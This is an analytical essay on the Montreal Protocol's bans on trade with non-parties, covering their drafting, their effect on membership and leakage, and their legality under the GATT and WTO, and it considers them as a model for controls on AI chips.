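# The Montreal Protocol's trade bans on non-parties as a precedent for AI chip controls

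## What Article 4 requires

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty under which states cut, and in most cases end, the production and use of gases that thin the ozone layer. Article 4 requires parties (states that have joined the treaty) to ban trade in those gases with non-parties (states that have not). A similar kind of rule would appear in a treaty that kept non-members from getting AI chips, the specialised processors that developers use in large numbers to train and run advanced AI models.

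Ozone in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet-B radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and harms crops and marine life. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) destroy this ozone. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes them as cheap, non-toxic, non-flammable and very stable. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which attacks the ozone. In 1985 governments agreed the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty that set no limits, and two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

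The Protocol set limits on a list of "controlled substances", which at first held five CFCs and three halons, gases used to fight fires. Parties had to limit both production and consumption, halving those of CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998 and freezing those of halons. At later meetings they added chemicals to the list and replaced cuts with phase-outs. Developed countries had to phase out the original CFCs by the end of 1995 and developing countries by 2010. In November 2026 the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that administers the treaty, said that 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out.

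A CFC molecule does the same damage wherever it is released, and an intact ozone layer protects every country, whether or not it joins the treaty. A state could therefore free ride by staying outside and benefiting while others paid for the switch to substitutes. Limits on CFCs could also cause leakage, the shift of production or use to places where the limits do not apply. If parties cut back while a non-party kept selling cheap CFCs and the refrigerators that used them, factories had a reason to move there. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note for the negotiators of a plastics treaty, lists free riding and giving outsiders a reason to join among the key challenges for environmental treaties generally. The OECD says the Protocol's trade measures were meant to achieve universal participation and prevent industrial relocation, but warns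 that their effect on either is hard to separate from that of the treaty's other instruments.

### The chemicals themselves

The Ozone Secretariat publishes both the 1987 text of Article 4 and an amended text, and the two differ enough to matter for anyone citing the article as a model.

| Paragraph | 1987 text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| 1: imports of controlled substances | Every party bans them from non-parties | The same, with a start date for each group of substances |
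| 2: exports of controlled substances | Only developing-country parties ban them, from 1993 | Every party bans them, group by group |
| 3: imports of products containing the substances | Ban on a list that the parties draw up; a party may object and opt out | The same, with further lists planned for some later groups |
| 4: imports of products made with the substances | Parties decide whether a ban is feasible | The same, for some later groups too |
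| 5 to 7: technology and export finance | Parties discourage technology exports and give no new export subsidies or credit | Parties discourage technology exports "to the fullest practicable extent"; finance rule unchanged |
| 8: compliant non-parties | Imports from them may continue | Imports and exports may continue |
| 9: meaning of "non-party" | No such paragraph | Judged separately for each substance |

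The import ban came first. Parties had one year from the treaty's entry into force to stop buying controlled substances from non-parties. The Protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, so the ban began at the start of 1990. *Article 16* (Ozone Secretariat) had required at least eleven ratifications before entry into force, from states that together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. The ban therefore could not start with only a small share of the market behind it, and when it began, non-party producers lost access to most of the world's market.

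In the 1987 text, paragraph 2 banned exports to non-parties only for parties "operating under paragraph 1 of Article 5", which means developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed CFCs and halons per person a year. Article 5 let these countries comply with the limits ten years late. The export rule looks odd because developed countries, which made most of the CFCs, faced no export ban.

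Parties that exported to non-parties faced an accounting rule. The Protocol limits a party's consumption as well as its production, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Each figure is weighted by how much ozone the chemical destroys, so ten tonnes of CFC-115, with a weight of 0.6, count as six. From 1 January 1993, a party may no longer subtract its exports to non-parties, under the 1987 version of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 3*.

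Suppose a developed country makes 100 weighted units, imports 10, sells 30 to parties and sells 10 to non-parties. Until the end of 1992, its consumption is 100 + 10 − 30 − 10 = 70, which is also the amount that stays in the country. From 1993, it can no longer subtract exports to non-parties, so its consumption is counted as 100 + 10 − 30 = 80, although 70 units still stay in the country. If its limit is 70, it can give up the sale to non-parties and make 90 units. It can keep the sale and still make only 90, which leaves 60 units for use at home instead of 70. Or it can persuade its customer to join the treaty, so that it can subtract the 10 units again and its count returns to 70. The OECD describes that last response as the purpose of the rule.

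The formula discouraged exports to non-parties without forbidding them, and the deterrent grew stronger as the limits fell. Under the tightened schedule for CFCs, a developed country's consumption limit dropped to a quarter of its 1986 level in 1994 and to zero in 1996, apart from uses that the parties agreed were essential. After that, a developed country that made new CFCs for a non-party would have exceeded its consumption limit. The rule had much less force for developing countries in their ten-year grace period. That may be why the drafters instead banned those countries outright from exporting to non-parties, though no reason appears in the text.

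The London Amendment of 1990 removed the distinction and required every party to ban exports of the original CFCs and halons to non-parties from 1 January 1993, the day the accounting rule took effect. But an amendment binds only the states that ratify it, and 65 parties had ratified this one by the end of July 1993, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). For developed countries that had not, the accounting rule remained the only limit on these exports. The rule is still in the Ozone Secretariat's current text of *Article 3*.

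### Products, technology and finance

A ban on CFCs alone would have left an obvious gap. The Protocol's definition of a controlled substance, in the consolidated *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, leaves out any chemical that is already inside a manufactured product, so a refrigerator charged with CFCs does not count as CFCs. Paragraph 3 deals with such goods by means of a list. The list, Annex D, took effect in May 1992 and named six categories:

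- air-conditioning units for cars and trucks
- domestic and commercial refrigeration, air-conditioning and heat-pump equipment
- aerosol products other than medical ones
- portable fire extinguishers
- insulation boards, panels and pipe covers
- pre-polymers, which are ingredients for foam

Parties that had not objected to the list had a year to ban imports of these goods from non-parties. The ban covers only imports, so paragraph 3 does not stop a party from selling a refrigerator to a non-party.

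The parties never drew up equivalent lists for the next groups of chemicals. According to the OECD, they judged that the benefit to the ozone layer would not justify the effort, because those chemicals were due to be phased out before a product ban could start and the main producing countries had already joined.

Paragraph 4 dealt with goods that were produced using CFCs but do not contain them. In the late 1980s there were many such goods, from electronics to flash-frozen food. The treaty required the parties to determine whether banning them was feasible. The parties' expert body, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, studied the question in 1993. Laboratories could detect traces of CFCs in some goods, at great expense, but other goods, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvent, retained no traces. The panel concluded that the cost of detection far outweighed the benefit.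 In *Decision V/17*, which the Ozone Secretariat reproduces, the parties resolved that a ban was "not feasible" at that stage and asked the panel to keep the question under review. By 1997 the OECD thought it unlikely that anyone would revive the idea. Article 4 therefore restricts goods only on the basis of what a customs officer can establish about the goods themselves, not how they were made.

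The provisions on technology are the weakest in the article. Parties must "discourage" the export to non-parties of technology for producing or using controlled substances, which is much weaker than a ban, and the amended wording is more emphatic but changes little. Paragraph 6 is firmer and bars parties from giving new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports to non-parties of equipment, plants or technology that would help them produce the substances. Paragraph 7 exempts exports that help to contain, recycle or destroy the substances or to develop alternatives. So a party could not subsidise the sale of a CFC plant to a non-party, but a private firm could still sell one unless its own government stopped it.

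### Who counts as a non-party

Paragraph 8 lets trade continue with a state that has not joined the treaty if a meeting of the parties finds that the state fully complies with the treaty's limits and with Article 4 itself. The state must also have submitted data to prove it. Complying with Article 4 means refusing trade with other non-parties, so they cannot use the state to reach the treaty's market.

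Colombia was an early case. *Decision IV/17B*, adopted in 1992, applied the exception to Colombia from 1 January 1993, the day the export ban began, until the Protocol and the London Amendment entered into force for it. The parties noted that Colombia was fully complying and had submitted its data. They continued to use the exception long afterwards. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists later rulings for Belgium, Poland and Portugal, for Tajikistan, and for a group of seven states that included Kenya and Bahrain, all concerning an amendment the states had not ratified. Paragraph 8 also bears on whether the bans are compatible with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main world treaty on trade in goods, because the exception depends on a state's conduct rather than its signature.

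Those later cases arose because of paragraph 9, which the London Amendment added. It makes a state a non-party "with respect to a particular controlled substance" if the state has not accepted the limits on that substance. In 1997, by the OECD's count, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol, 116 the London Amendment and only 72 the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992. Parties to the London Amendment could sell CFC-12 to a country that had ratified only the Protocol, but they could not sell it carbon tetrachloride, a solvent and CFC ingredient that the London Amendment had brought under control. Each new amendment thus brought its own trade ban and its own group of non-parties, many of which had ratified all the earlier agreements.

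### Extension to later substances

This worked smoothly as long as a single amendment dealt with each group of chemicals. But two amendments covered hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry adopted as less harmful substitutes for CFCs. The Copenhagen Amendment limited their consumption, and the Beijing Amendment of 1999 limited their production and banned trade in them with non-parties from 1 January 2004. It was unclear whether a state that had accepted only the consumption limits counted as a party for HCFCs.

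The parties settled this by consensus in 2003, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XV/3*. A developed country counted as a non-party unless it was bound by both amendments. No developing country would count as a non-party until 2016, when developing countries' own HCFC limits were due to begin. Developed countries that had not yet ratified both amendments could avoid non-party status until the end of the parties' 2005 meeting. To do so, by 31 March 2004 they had to declare that they intended to ratify, certify that they were complying with the earlier rules, and supply data. When the parties later brought forward the developing countries' first HCFC limits, *Decision XX/9* moved the 2016 date to 1 January 2013 to match.

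The decision softened the ban considerably in practice. It exempted developing countries until they had obligations they could evade, and it gave countries that were slow to ratify almost two years' grace. The parties evidently wanted the ban mainly as a threat.

All states had joined the Protocol by 2009 and its first four amendments by 2014, according to the WTO secretariat's overview, *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*. Article 4 then had no non-parties to apply to until the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, which covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the replacements for CFCs and HCFCs in many cooling systems. HFCs do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and the amendment phases them down without ending their use. Most developed countries started with a 10 per cent cut in 2019 and must reach 85 per cent by 2036.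 Most developing countries froze their use in 2024 and must cut it by 80 per cent by 2045. A second group of developing countries starts in 2028 and must reach 85 per cent by 2047.

The amendment needed only twenty ratifications to enter into force, which it did on 1 January 2019. Its trade bans take effect on 1 January 2033 if at least 70 parties have ratified by then, or otherwise ninety days after the seventieth ratification, under Article IV(2) in the British government's print of the treaty, the FCDO's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024). Far more than 70 have already ratified. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) counted 175 of the Protocol's 198 parties in October 2026, and allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported 176 a month later. Five of the 22 parties that have not ratified are African: Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Libya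 and Sudan.

The original import ban gave non-parties one year after the treaty took effect, while the HFC bans give them fourteen. By 2033 the HFC limits will have started for every group of countries, so the parties should not need another special rule for states whose obligations have yet to begin. Until then, Article 4 does not bar trade with any country. Still, the Ozone Secretariat's *Ratification of the Kigali Amendment* (February 2017) already listed avoiding trade controls among the benefits of ratifying.

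## How the trade bans affected membership and leakage

Without trade restrictions, a state acting in its narrow self-interest does best to free ride on an ozone treaty, however many others join. Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, argues that the trade bans in Article 4 changed this. Once enough states are members, an outsider loses more from being cut off from trade than it saves by not complying, so it does better to join. Economists call this a coordination game, because each state then wants to do what most of the others do. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) give the general version of the argument in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*.

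### When joining pays

Suppose there are 100 identical states. Complying with the treaty costs a state 10 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. Without a trade ban, a state that joins loses 9 on net, whatever the others do. So no state joins, although each would be 90 better off if all did.

Now suppose that members refuse to trade with non-members, and that each severed trade link costs both sides 0.2. If k other states have joined, a state that joins as well receives k + 1, pays 10, and loses 0.2 for each of the 99 − k states still outside. A state that stays out receives k and loses 0.2 for each of the k members. The gain from joining is therefore:

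(k + 1) − 10 − 0.2(99 − k) − (k − 0.2k) = 0.4k − 28.8

| Other members (k) | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −28.8 | 0 | −28.8 |
| 40 | 19.2 | 32 | −12.8 |
| 72 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 0 |
| 73 | 58.8 | 58.4 | 0.4 |
| 99 | 90 | 79.2 | 10.8 |

A state gains by joining once at least 73 others have. Membership is stable both when no state has joined, because the first to join would lose 28.8, and when every state has joined, because any state that left would lose 10.8. Every state prefers full membership, but if none has joined, no state can bring it about by acting alone.

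In Barrett and Dannenberg's general formula, the tipping point is half the number of other states, plus the net cost of complying divided by twice the cost of a severed link. Here that is 49.5 + 9/0.4 = 72. The tipping point is always above half of the other states, so a government that thinks each of the others is equally likely to join or stay out will find it safer to stay out. A ban can also be too weak to deter free riding. If a severed link cost only 0.05, an outsider facing 99 members would lose 4.95, less than the 9 it saves, so states would do better by free riding at every level of membership.

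An entry-into-force threshold helps by letting states ratify early without risk. If the treaty binds nobody until 74 states have ratified, an early ratifier owes nothing before then and is better off inside afterward. Barrett and Dannenberg interpret the Montreal Protocol's threshold in this way. The actual threshold depended mostly on share of consumption, which makes sense when states differ in size, since losing trade with the United States hurts more than losing trade with a small importer.

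They also tested the idea on students at two German universities, who played in groups of five for cash. In one version, a single player could impose the linked game, in which players who did not contribute to the common good lost the gains from trade with those who did. In the other, the linked game began only if the number of players who voted for it passed the tipping point, and those who voted for it had to contribute.

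When trade was worth a lot, 19 of 20 groups tried the linked game without a threshold, and four of those failed to coordinate. With a threshold, 19 of 20 tried it and almost all succeeded. When trade was worth less, all 20 groups tried it without a threshold, but fewer than half succeeded. With a threshold, three-quarters tried it and succeeded. The voting rule forced much of the cooperation, so the success rates with a threshold partly reflect the rule itself and are less informative than the failures without one.

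### When the threat is credible

Members lose trade too, so outsiders may doubt that they will carry out a ban. In the example, if only ten states have joined, each member loses 18 by ending trade with the 90 outsiders. Each outsider loses only 2, less than the 9 it saves by staying out, so none joins and the ban leaves the members worse off. With 99 members, each loses 0.2 by cutting off the last outsider but gains 1 if that outsider then joins. If the outsider would stay out regardless, the ban is worth carrying out only if it prevents leakage that would harm each member by more than 0.2.

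Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that leakage made the Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade credible. Parties had their own reason to refuse cheap CFCs from non-parties, because those imports would have undone their cuts. He warns that threats typically become less credible as they become more severe, so a broader trade embargo might have worked less well.

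The import ban bound parties from 1990, when China and India were still outside the Protocol, but the bans applied to most of the states that mattered for only a short time. Barrett's claim that the parties never imposed the restrictions, because the threat was enough, is therefore wrong if taken literally.

### Who joined, and when

The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* puts the initial membership at 46 countries, including the United States, France, Germany and Japan. Membership had reached 170 by September 1999, ten years before it became universal. *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023) calculates that developed countries took an average of 4.67 years to ratify the Protocol and developing countries 6.93. Membership would grow this way if the tipping argument were correct, but also if states joined because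 substitutes became cheaper or aid became available.

South Korea is the usual example of a state that joined because of the bans. It exported refrigerators and cars, and it joined in 1992, the year the list of restricted products took effect. The timing is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

In *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996), Duncan Brack concluded that the trade provisions contributed significantly to attracting signatories and limiting ozone depletion.

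The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre is more sceptical. In *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000), she writes that the bans gave countries that wanted to use CFCs but could not make them an obvious reason to join. Countries that could make their own had much less to fear, and if enough of them stayed out, they could supply other non-parties and form a rival trading bloc. Mexico was the only developing-country producer to sign at the start. Nigeria and Venezuela were the only other major CFC users in the developing world to join before the parties met in London to revise the treaty. China and India, which forecasters expected to account for a third of world CFC consumption by 2008, stayed out.

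An outsider's loss from the trade bans depends on what it buys from members and sells to them, a difference the worked example leaves out because it treats all states as identical. A large country with its own CFC plants and a large home market may lose little from a ban on trade in CFCs alone. The ban on products containing CFCs increased its potential loss, since it could still lose export sales of refrigerators and air conditioners.

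### What the statistics can isolate

Economists have tried to infer from ratification dates whether states influenced one another. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, assumes that each government decides in every period whether to join and that the benefit of membership grows over time. Ratifications speed up if other states' membership makes joining more attractive and slow down if it makes free riding more attractive, so the dates indicate which effect is stronger. Barrett and Dannenberg cite this work as showing that early ratifications caused later ones because of the trade restriction.

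Ratification dates can show that states followed one another, but not why. A government might have followed because of the trade bans, or because it learned from others that compliance was affordable. *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements* (Werth, Russo and Miessi Sanches, 2024) allows for a related possibility by modelling global treaties in which countries are unsure how much they will gain when others ratify.

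Lundberg and colleagues estimated how a country's chance of ratifying each amendment in a given year changed with the number of regional trade agreements it belonged to, and with the number of clauses in those agreements about ozone-depleting substances or the Protocol. The ranges below come from the two statistical models they used.

| Amendment | Higher chance of ratifying in a given year, per trade agreement | Further increase, per ozone clause |
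|---|---|---|
| London (1990) | 36–45% | 22–30% |
| Copenhagen (1992) | 14–33% | 34–180% |
| Montreal (1997) | 5–61% | 10–112% |
| Beijing (1999) | 8–48% | 16–77% |

These results are consistent with countries ratifying to protect their trade. But the ranges are wide, and the study measures the effect of trade agreements, not of Article 4. A government opening up its economy may sign trade agreements and ratify environmental treaties for the same reasons. One of the two models controls for fixed differences between countries, but not for a change like this. The study also excludes the original 1987 Protocol, because most states had joined it before trade agreements with ozone clauses existed, so it cannot show whether the bans led states to join the treaty in the first place.

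*How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, published by the Institute of Directors, credits the Kigali Amendment's trade measure with making ratification in every country's interest. But most parties have already ratified the amendment, years before its bans on HFC trade begin. Either the threat of later bans was enough to persuade them, or most of them had other reasons to ratify.

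### Money, time and substitutes

The strongest rival explanation for the protocol's wide membership is the Multilateral Fund, created by the London Amendment of 1990, through which developed countries pay developing countries' costs of complying. DeSombre calls the Fund the element that allowed universal participation. Her best evidence is that China joined soon after the parties agreed on the Fund, and India followed in 1992. By early 1999 developed countries had contributed more than $847 million, and the Fund's executive committee had approved nearly 3,000 projects.

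Money also influenced countries that had already joined. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, found that the Fund did more than the treaty's compliance committee to get developing countries to report their data. The parties threatened to withdraw funding only once, from Mauritania, and got almost immediate results. This evidence concerns compliance rather than accession, but it suggests how much the money mattered to poorer governments.

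The London Amendment created the Multilateral Fund and also required every party to ban exports to non-parties. China and India therefore faced, at nearly the same time, a new reward for joining and a stricter ban if they stayed out. This makes the order of events less decisive as evidence of why they joined.

A fund and a trade ban also reinforce each other. In the worked example, suppose a fund pays 4 of each state's cost of 10, leaving aside who finances it. The net cost of joining falls from 9 to 5, and a state joins once 63 others have, instead of 73. If the fund pays more than 9, states join without any ban. Barrett lists the Protocol's Fund, the trade restriction and the easier initial limits for developing countries among the reasons for the Protocol's success.

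DeSombre judges that giving developing countries extra time was not enough by itself to convince most of them to join. The original treaty also acknowledged their need for aid but did not specify how they would get it. *Who will win the ozone game*, a game-theoretic analysis of the Protocol, describes the grace period as a cause of instability in the agreement.

Substitutes also lowered the cost of joining, but the treaty helped to produce them. DuPont, the largest American CFC manufacturer, stopped most of its research into alternatives around 1980 and resumed it in 1986, when negotiations were under way. Many substitutes sold for five to ten times the price of the CFCs they replaced, so companies needed customers who had no choice but to switch. According to DeSombre, regulation provided those customers. In 1988 DuPont and AT&T announced competitively priced substitutes for uses such as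 electronics and food packaging.

American producers also had commercial reasons to support a treaty. They expected strict rules at home and did not want foreign competitors to escape them. Some were already patenting next-generation chemicals and, as Rabe (2026) observes, saw an advantage in the Protocol's mix of trade restrictions and subsidies. Companies that might otherwise have lobbied against losing exports stood to gain from the switch to new chemicals. This helps explain why the United States backed the treaty and why outsiders could believe the threat of a ban, but it explains much less about why India joined.

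The bans probably sped up accession, especially among states that depended on imports. The Multilateral Fund was probably at least as important as the bans for the large producers. No available study compares the Protocol with a version that had no trade bans, so any estimate of the bans' separate effect is a guess.

### Leakage among the parties

As membership grew, there were fewer places outside the treaty for production to move to. But Article 4 does not restrict trade between parties, so production could still move to developing-country parties, which had later deadlines and could legally make CFCs until 2010. Some companies from developed countries set up joint ventures there. By 1999, DeSombre reports, China made 90 per cent of the world's halons, and global halon emissions were still rising by 3 per cent a year.

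The same difference in deadlines contributed to a black market in the 1990s. Industry estimates suggested that smugglers supplied up to 20 per cent of the CFCs in use, and in some American ports only narcotics smuggling was worth more than CFC smuggling. Demand came largely from owners of older cars, since converting an air conditioner to a substitute cost $200 to $800. A US tax on CFCs, which reached $5.35 a pound by 1995, helped make legal supplies at least ten times as expensive as illegal ones.

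Smugglers declared cargoes as goods in transit to another country, or passed off new CFCs as recycled ones, which buyers could legally use. Observers traced much of the supply to Russia, and some crossed the border from Mexico. Both countries were parties, so the ban on trade with non-parties did not cover these shipments. The parties responded in 1997 by agreeing on a licensing system for imports and exports. DeSombre expected the problem to fade as old cars left the road, and she argued that the tax and the grace period had done more good than the smuggling did harm.

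In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, eight years after the final phase-out date for developing countries. Lundberg and colleagues cite measurements published in 2019 that traced an increase to eastern China. China was a party, so Article 4 gave other states no grounds to stop trading with it. The parties can suspend a state's rights under the treaty, and the state could then lose both trade in the chemicals and money from the Fund, but as of 2022 they had never done so. Barrett had noted this weakness in his discussion of climate treaties, where he argued that if trade restrictions apply only to states that stay out, a state can escape them by joining and then failing to comply.

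Some governments have tried to fill this gap through regional trade agreements, 44 of which include commitments on ozone-depleting substances. Lundberg and colleagues compared countries' use of the chemicals in the three years before and after they signed 265 trade agreements. After an agreement without an ozone clause, annual CFC use rose by about 980 tonnes, weighted by ozone damage, relative to the treaty's targets, although the average country remained within its limit. The effect reversed after agreements with a clause. Being able to enforce the clause through the agreement's dispute procedure made no clear difference to CFC or halon use.

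That finding depends on which date is used for each agreement. Abman, Lundberg and Szmurlo (2022) repeated the comparison in an earlier version of the study, *Trade, Emissions and Environmental Spillovers*, using the date each agreement took effect instead of the date it was signed. The estimated effect of an ozone clause on CFC use shrank by more than four-fifths, and they could no longer distinguish it from zero.

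## Whether trade bans on non-members are lawful

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol requires trade bans on non-parties, but many of the governments that negotiated it had already promised under the GATT not to impose such bans. A state outside the Protocol keeps its GATT rights, because a treaty cannot bind a state that has not consented to it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) now administers the GATT. If a party to the London Amendment refused to import carbon tetrachloride from a WTO member because that member had not ratified the amendment, the exporting country could complain to the WTO. The importer would need a defence within the GATT itself, because the Protocol's requirement would not be enough.

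### What the GATT forbids and what it excuses

Under Article I of the GATT, a member that gives an advantage to goods from or bound for one country must give the same advantage to like goods from or bound for every other member. The importer in the example still buys carbon tetrachloride from parties, so it treats identical chemicals differently according to their origin. Article XI prohibits bans and quotas on imports and exports, with narrow exceptions, but allows duties, taxes and other charges. Under Article XIII, a member that does restrict quantities must restrict all countries' goods alike. The OECD thought the Protocol's bans could raise questions under all three articles.

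Article XX excuses some measures that break these rules. Paragraph (b) covers measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". Paragraph (g) covers measures that relate to conserving exhaustible natural resources, if the member also restricts its own production or consumption. A measure that fits either paragraph must also satisfy the article's opening clause, which forbids disguised restrictions on trade and "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail".

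For CFCs, the harm to health and the risk of leakage make most of the argument under paragraph (b) easy. The hard part is showing that the trade bans were "necessary". GATT panels had refused to call a measure necessary if the member could reasonably have used an alternative that conflicted less with the GATT. A complainant could have pointed to the Multilateral Fund as such an alternative, but aid does not stop a state that stays outside the Protocol from selling cheap CFCs to parties.

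Paragraph (g) has a looser test. A measure need only relate to conserving an exhaustible resource and accompany domestic restrictions, which the Protocol's own limits provide. It was less clear that the ozone layer counted as an exhaustible resource, though a WTO panel accepted in 1996 that clean air did.

In February 1987, before the negotiators settled the text, their sub-group on trade provisionally concluded that paragraph (b), and possibly (g), would permit discrimination against non-parties if the measures were clearly not arbitrary or unjustifiable. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) adds that several experts thought there would be no discrimination to excuse if the bans spared non-parties that could demonstrate full compliance. The sub-group's draft put that exemption in square brackets, which usually mean that delegates have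 not agreed on the wording, but it survived as paragraph 8 of Article 4.

The exemption helps most with the opening clause. Without it, the ban would cover a non-party that had given up CFCs as well as one that was building new CFC factories. It would treat the first country worse than a party with the same policy, only because that country had not ratified the Protocol. With the exemption, the parties can argue that they distinguish between countries based on what those countries do about CFCs.

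Paragraph 8 still leaves a gap because it refers to the limits for developed countries but not to the ten-year delay for developing ones. Under that wording, a developing country outside the treaty had to meet earlier deadlines than one inside it, and it could have argued that the same conditions prevailed in both.

### From tuna to shrimp

In 1991, a year after the Protocol's first import ban took effect, a GATT panel cast doubt on using Article XX to defend such bans. The United States had banned tuna from Mexico because Mexican boats killed too many dolphins. The panel ruled that Article XX(b) and (g) did not let a country protect animals or resources outside its own jurisdiction, and that the United States had not exhausted other options, such as an international agreement. In 1994 a second panel dropped the territorial limit but ruled that a country could not use trade bans to force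 others to change their policies.

That second ruling would have counted against Article 4, which was meant to change other countries' policies. But GATT panel reports took effect only if the members adopted them by consensus, and the members adopted neither report. Both cases also concerned bans that the United States had imposed unilaterally. The Protocol was the kind of agreement the first panel said the United States should have sought, and the ozone layer protects each party's own population.

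The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, took a different approach in 1998. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not require trawlers to use devices that let sea turtles escape. The Appellate Body held that a measure can qualify under Article XX even if it makes market access depend on the exporting country's policies. The American ban still failed under the article's opening clause, because the United States had required exporting countries to adopt essentially its own programme, whatever their local conditions, and had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas without making a comparable effort with the Asian countries that complained. The United States then agreed to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness and pursued talks in the Indian Ocean region. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban against a challenge from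 Malaysia.

Article 4 looks much safer under the shrimp rulings than under the tuna ones, because almost any state could join the Protocol and paragraph 8 exempts non-parties with equivalent policies. But no state has ever challenged Article 4 at the GATT or the WTO. By 1997 the OECD counted only 24 non-parties, with about 120 million people in total, and none was a significant producer or consumer. States that had joined the Protocol but not a later amendment had more trade at stake, but they would have been challenging a treaty they belonged to. The lack of a challenge is therefore weak evidence that the bans are lawful.

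WTO practice still treats these bans as restrictions that need a justification. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, cites guidance that members should notify restrictions they adopt under the Montreal Protocol and justify them under a WTO provision. The WTO's *Hong Kong, China #5098 (v.8)* (2026) shows that Hong Kong did this in October 2026 for its ban on trade with non-parties, citing Article XX(b). Hong Kong extended the ban to HFCs in December 2025, seven years before the Protocol's Article 4 requires it, so it cannot yet defend that part of the ban as a treaty duty.

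### Taiwan, which could not join

Taiwan could not join the Protocol because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it made CFCs and traded them with Hong Kong, then a British colony. Papers in the files of the Foreign Office's Hong Kong Department show how British officials dealt with this in 1992 and 1993.

Paragraph 8 was of little use because it required a meeting of the parties to find Taiwan compliant, and China was a party. At the Copenhagen meeting in November 1992, British diplomats explored a formal decision by the parties and, failing that, an informal understanding outside the meeting. According to the FCO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), a public statement by Taiwan ended any prospect of Chinese agreement. Hogwood noted in the FCO letter that a two-thirds majority could in theory outvote China, but thought other governments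 would be unwilling to risk China's withdrawal from the Protocol.

The remaining issue was the wording of Article 4, which bans trade with "any State not party". *Montreal Protocol* (January 1993), a letter from the Department of Trade and Industry, compared two readings. Under option (a), Taiwan was not a state, so it could not be a "State not party" and trade could continue. Under option (b), Taiwan was outside the treaty and the bans applied. The department preferred (a), which was also the American reading. A draft of the FCO letter shows that Britain based its advice to Hong Kong on the same reading. The European Commission adopted (b) because the European regulation that implemented the Protocol referred to "non-Parties" without mentioning states.

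In *Montreal Protocol* (1993), Foreign Office lawyer Jill Barrett advised that option (a) was legitimate but "rather literal", and did not fully fit the treaty's environmental aims. She warned that the Commission's reading might produce a ban that nobody could lift. Hogwood admitted that option (a) gave up leverage over Taiwan. Britain had commercial reasons to accept that loss, since it wanted to protect Hong Kong's trade and British-owned factories in Taiwan.

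Taiwan was then negotiating to join the GATT as a separate customs territory, which does not require statehood. Fletcher, the trade official who wrote the January letter, argued that if Taiwan had brought its policies into line with the Protocol, a ban would be gratuitous and thus "probably GATT-illegal". His second letter, the DTI's *Montreal Protocol* (February 1993), considered what would follow if Taiwan did not comply. Fletcher thought that a ban would then meet Article XX(b), and that a government's policy on CFCs was one of the "conditions" in Article XX's opening clause. In his view, parties could therefore restrict trade with Taiwan as they did with other non-parties, although they would be acting outside the Protocol. He even argued that they would have to restrict it if they restricted trade with other GATT members that had similar policies.

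This was one official's view, not a ruling, but it is consistent with the Appellate Body's later reasoning in the shrimp case. For Fletcher, the legality of a ban depended on what Taiwan did about CFCs, regardless of whether it could sign the treaty. By June 1993, Jill Barrett was reviewing a draft European regulation that mostly used the Protocol's wording, "any State not party". Taiwan phased out CFCs and halons before 2010 without joining the Protocol.

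The same problem would be more serious in a treaty on AI chips, because Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones. If the treaty banned trade with all non-members and left exemptions to a political vote, one powerful member could block an exemption for Taiwan. Having a technical body grant exemptions based on a non-member's conduct would be more practical and easier to defend under the opening clause, and Taiwan could qualify.

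### The dispute over plastics

Negotiators of a treaty on plastic pollution have also argued about trade rules for non-parties. The European Union, Norway, Ecuador and the Cook Islands were among those that proposed such rules before the second round of talks. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, by the Center for International Environmental Law, a campaign group, supports them and finds nothing in WTO law that forbids them. But it warns that they could be discriminatory or protectionist if they do not mirror the rules that apply between parties.

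Opposing governments, including several large oil and plastics producers, say that trade rules belong at the WTO and that restrictions on non-parties would penalise countries for declining to join. The first objection is weak, since WTO members have signed several treaties with such provisions. The second is stronger if the treaty lets parties keep trading plastics among themselves. The Center suggests that negotiators consider banning imports from non-parties of all plastics the treaty covers, but that would be hard to reconcile with its own advice that the rules for non-parties mirror those between parties. The Protocol was easier to defend because its parties were ending their own use of CFCs.

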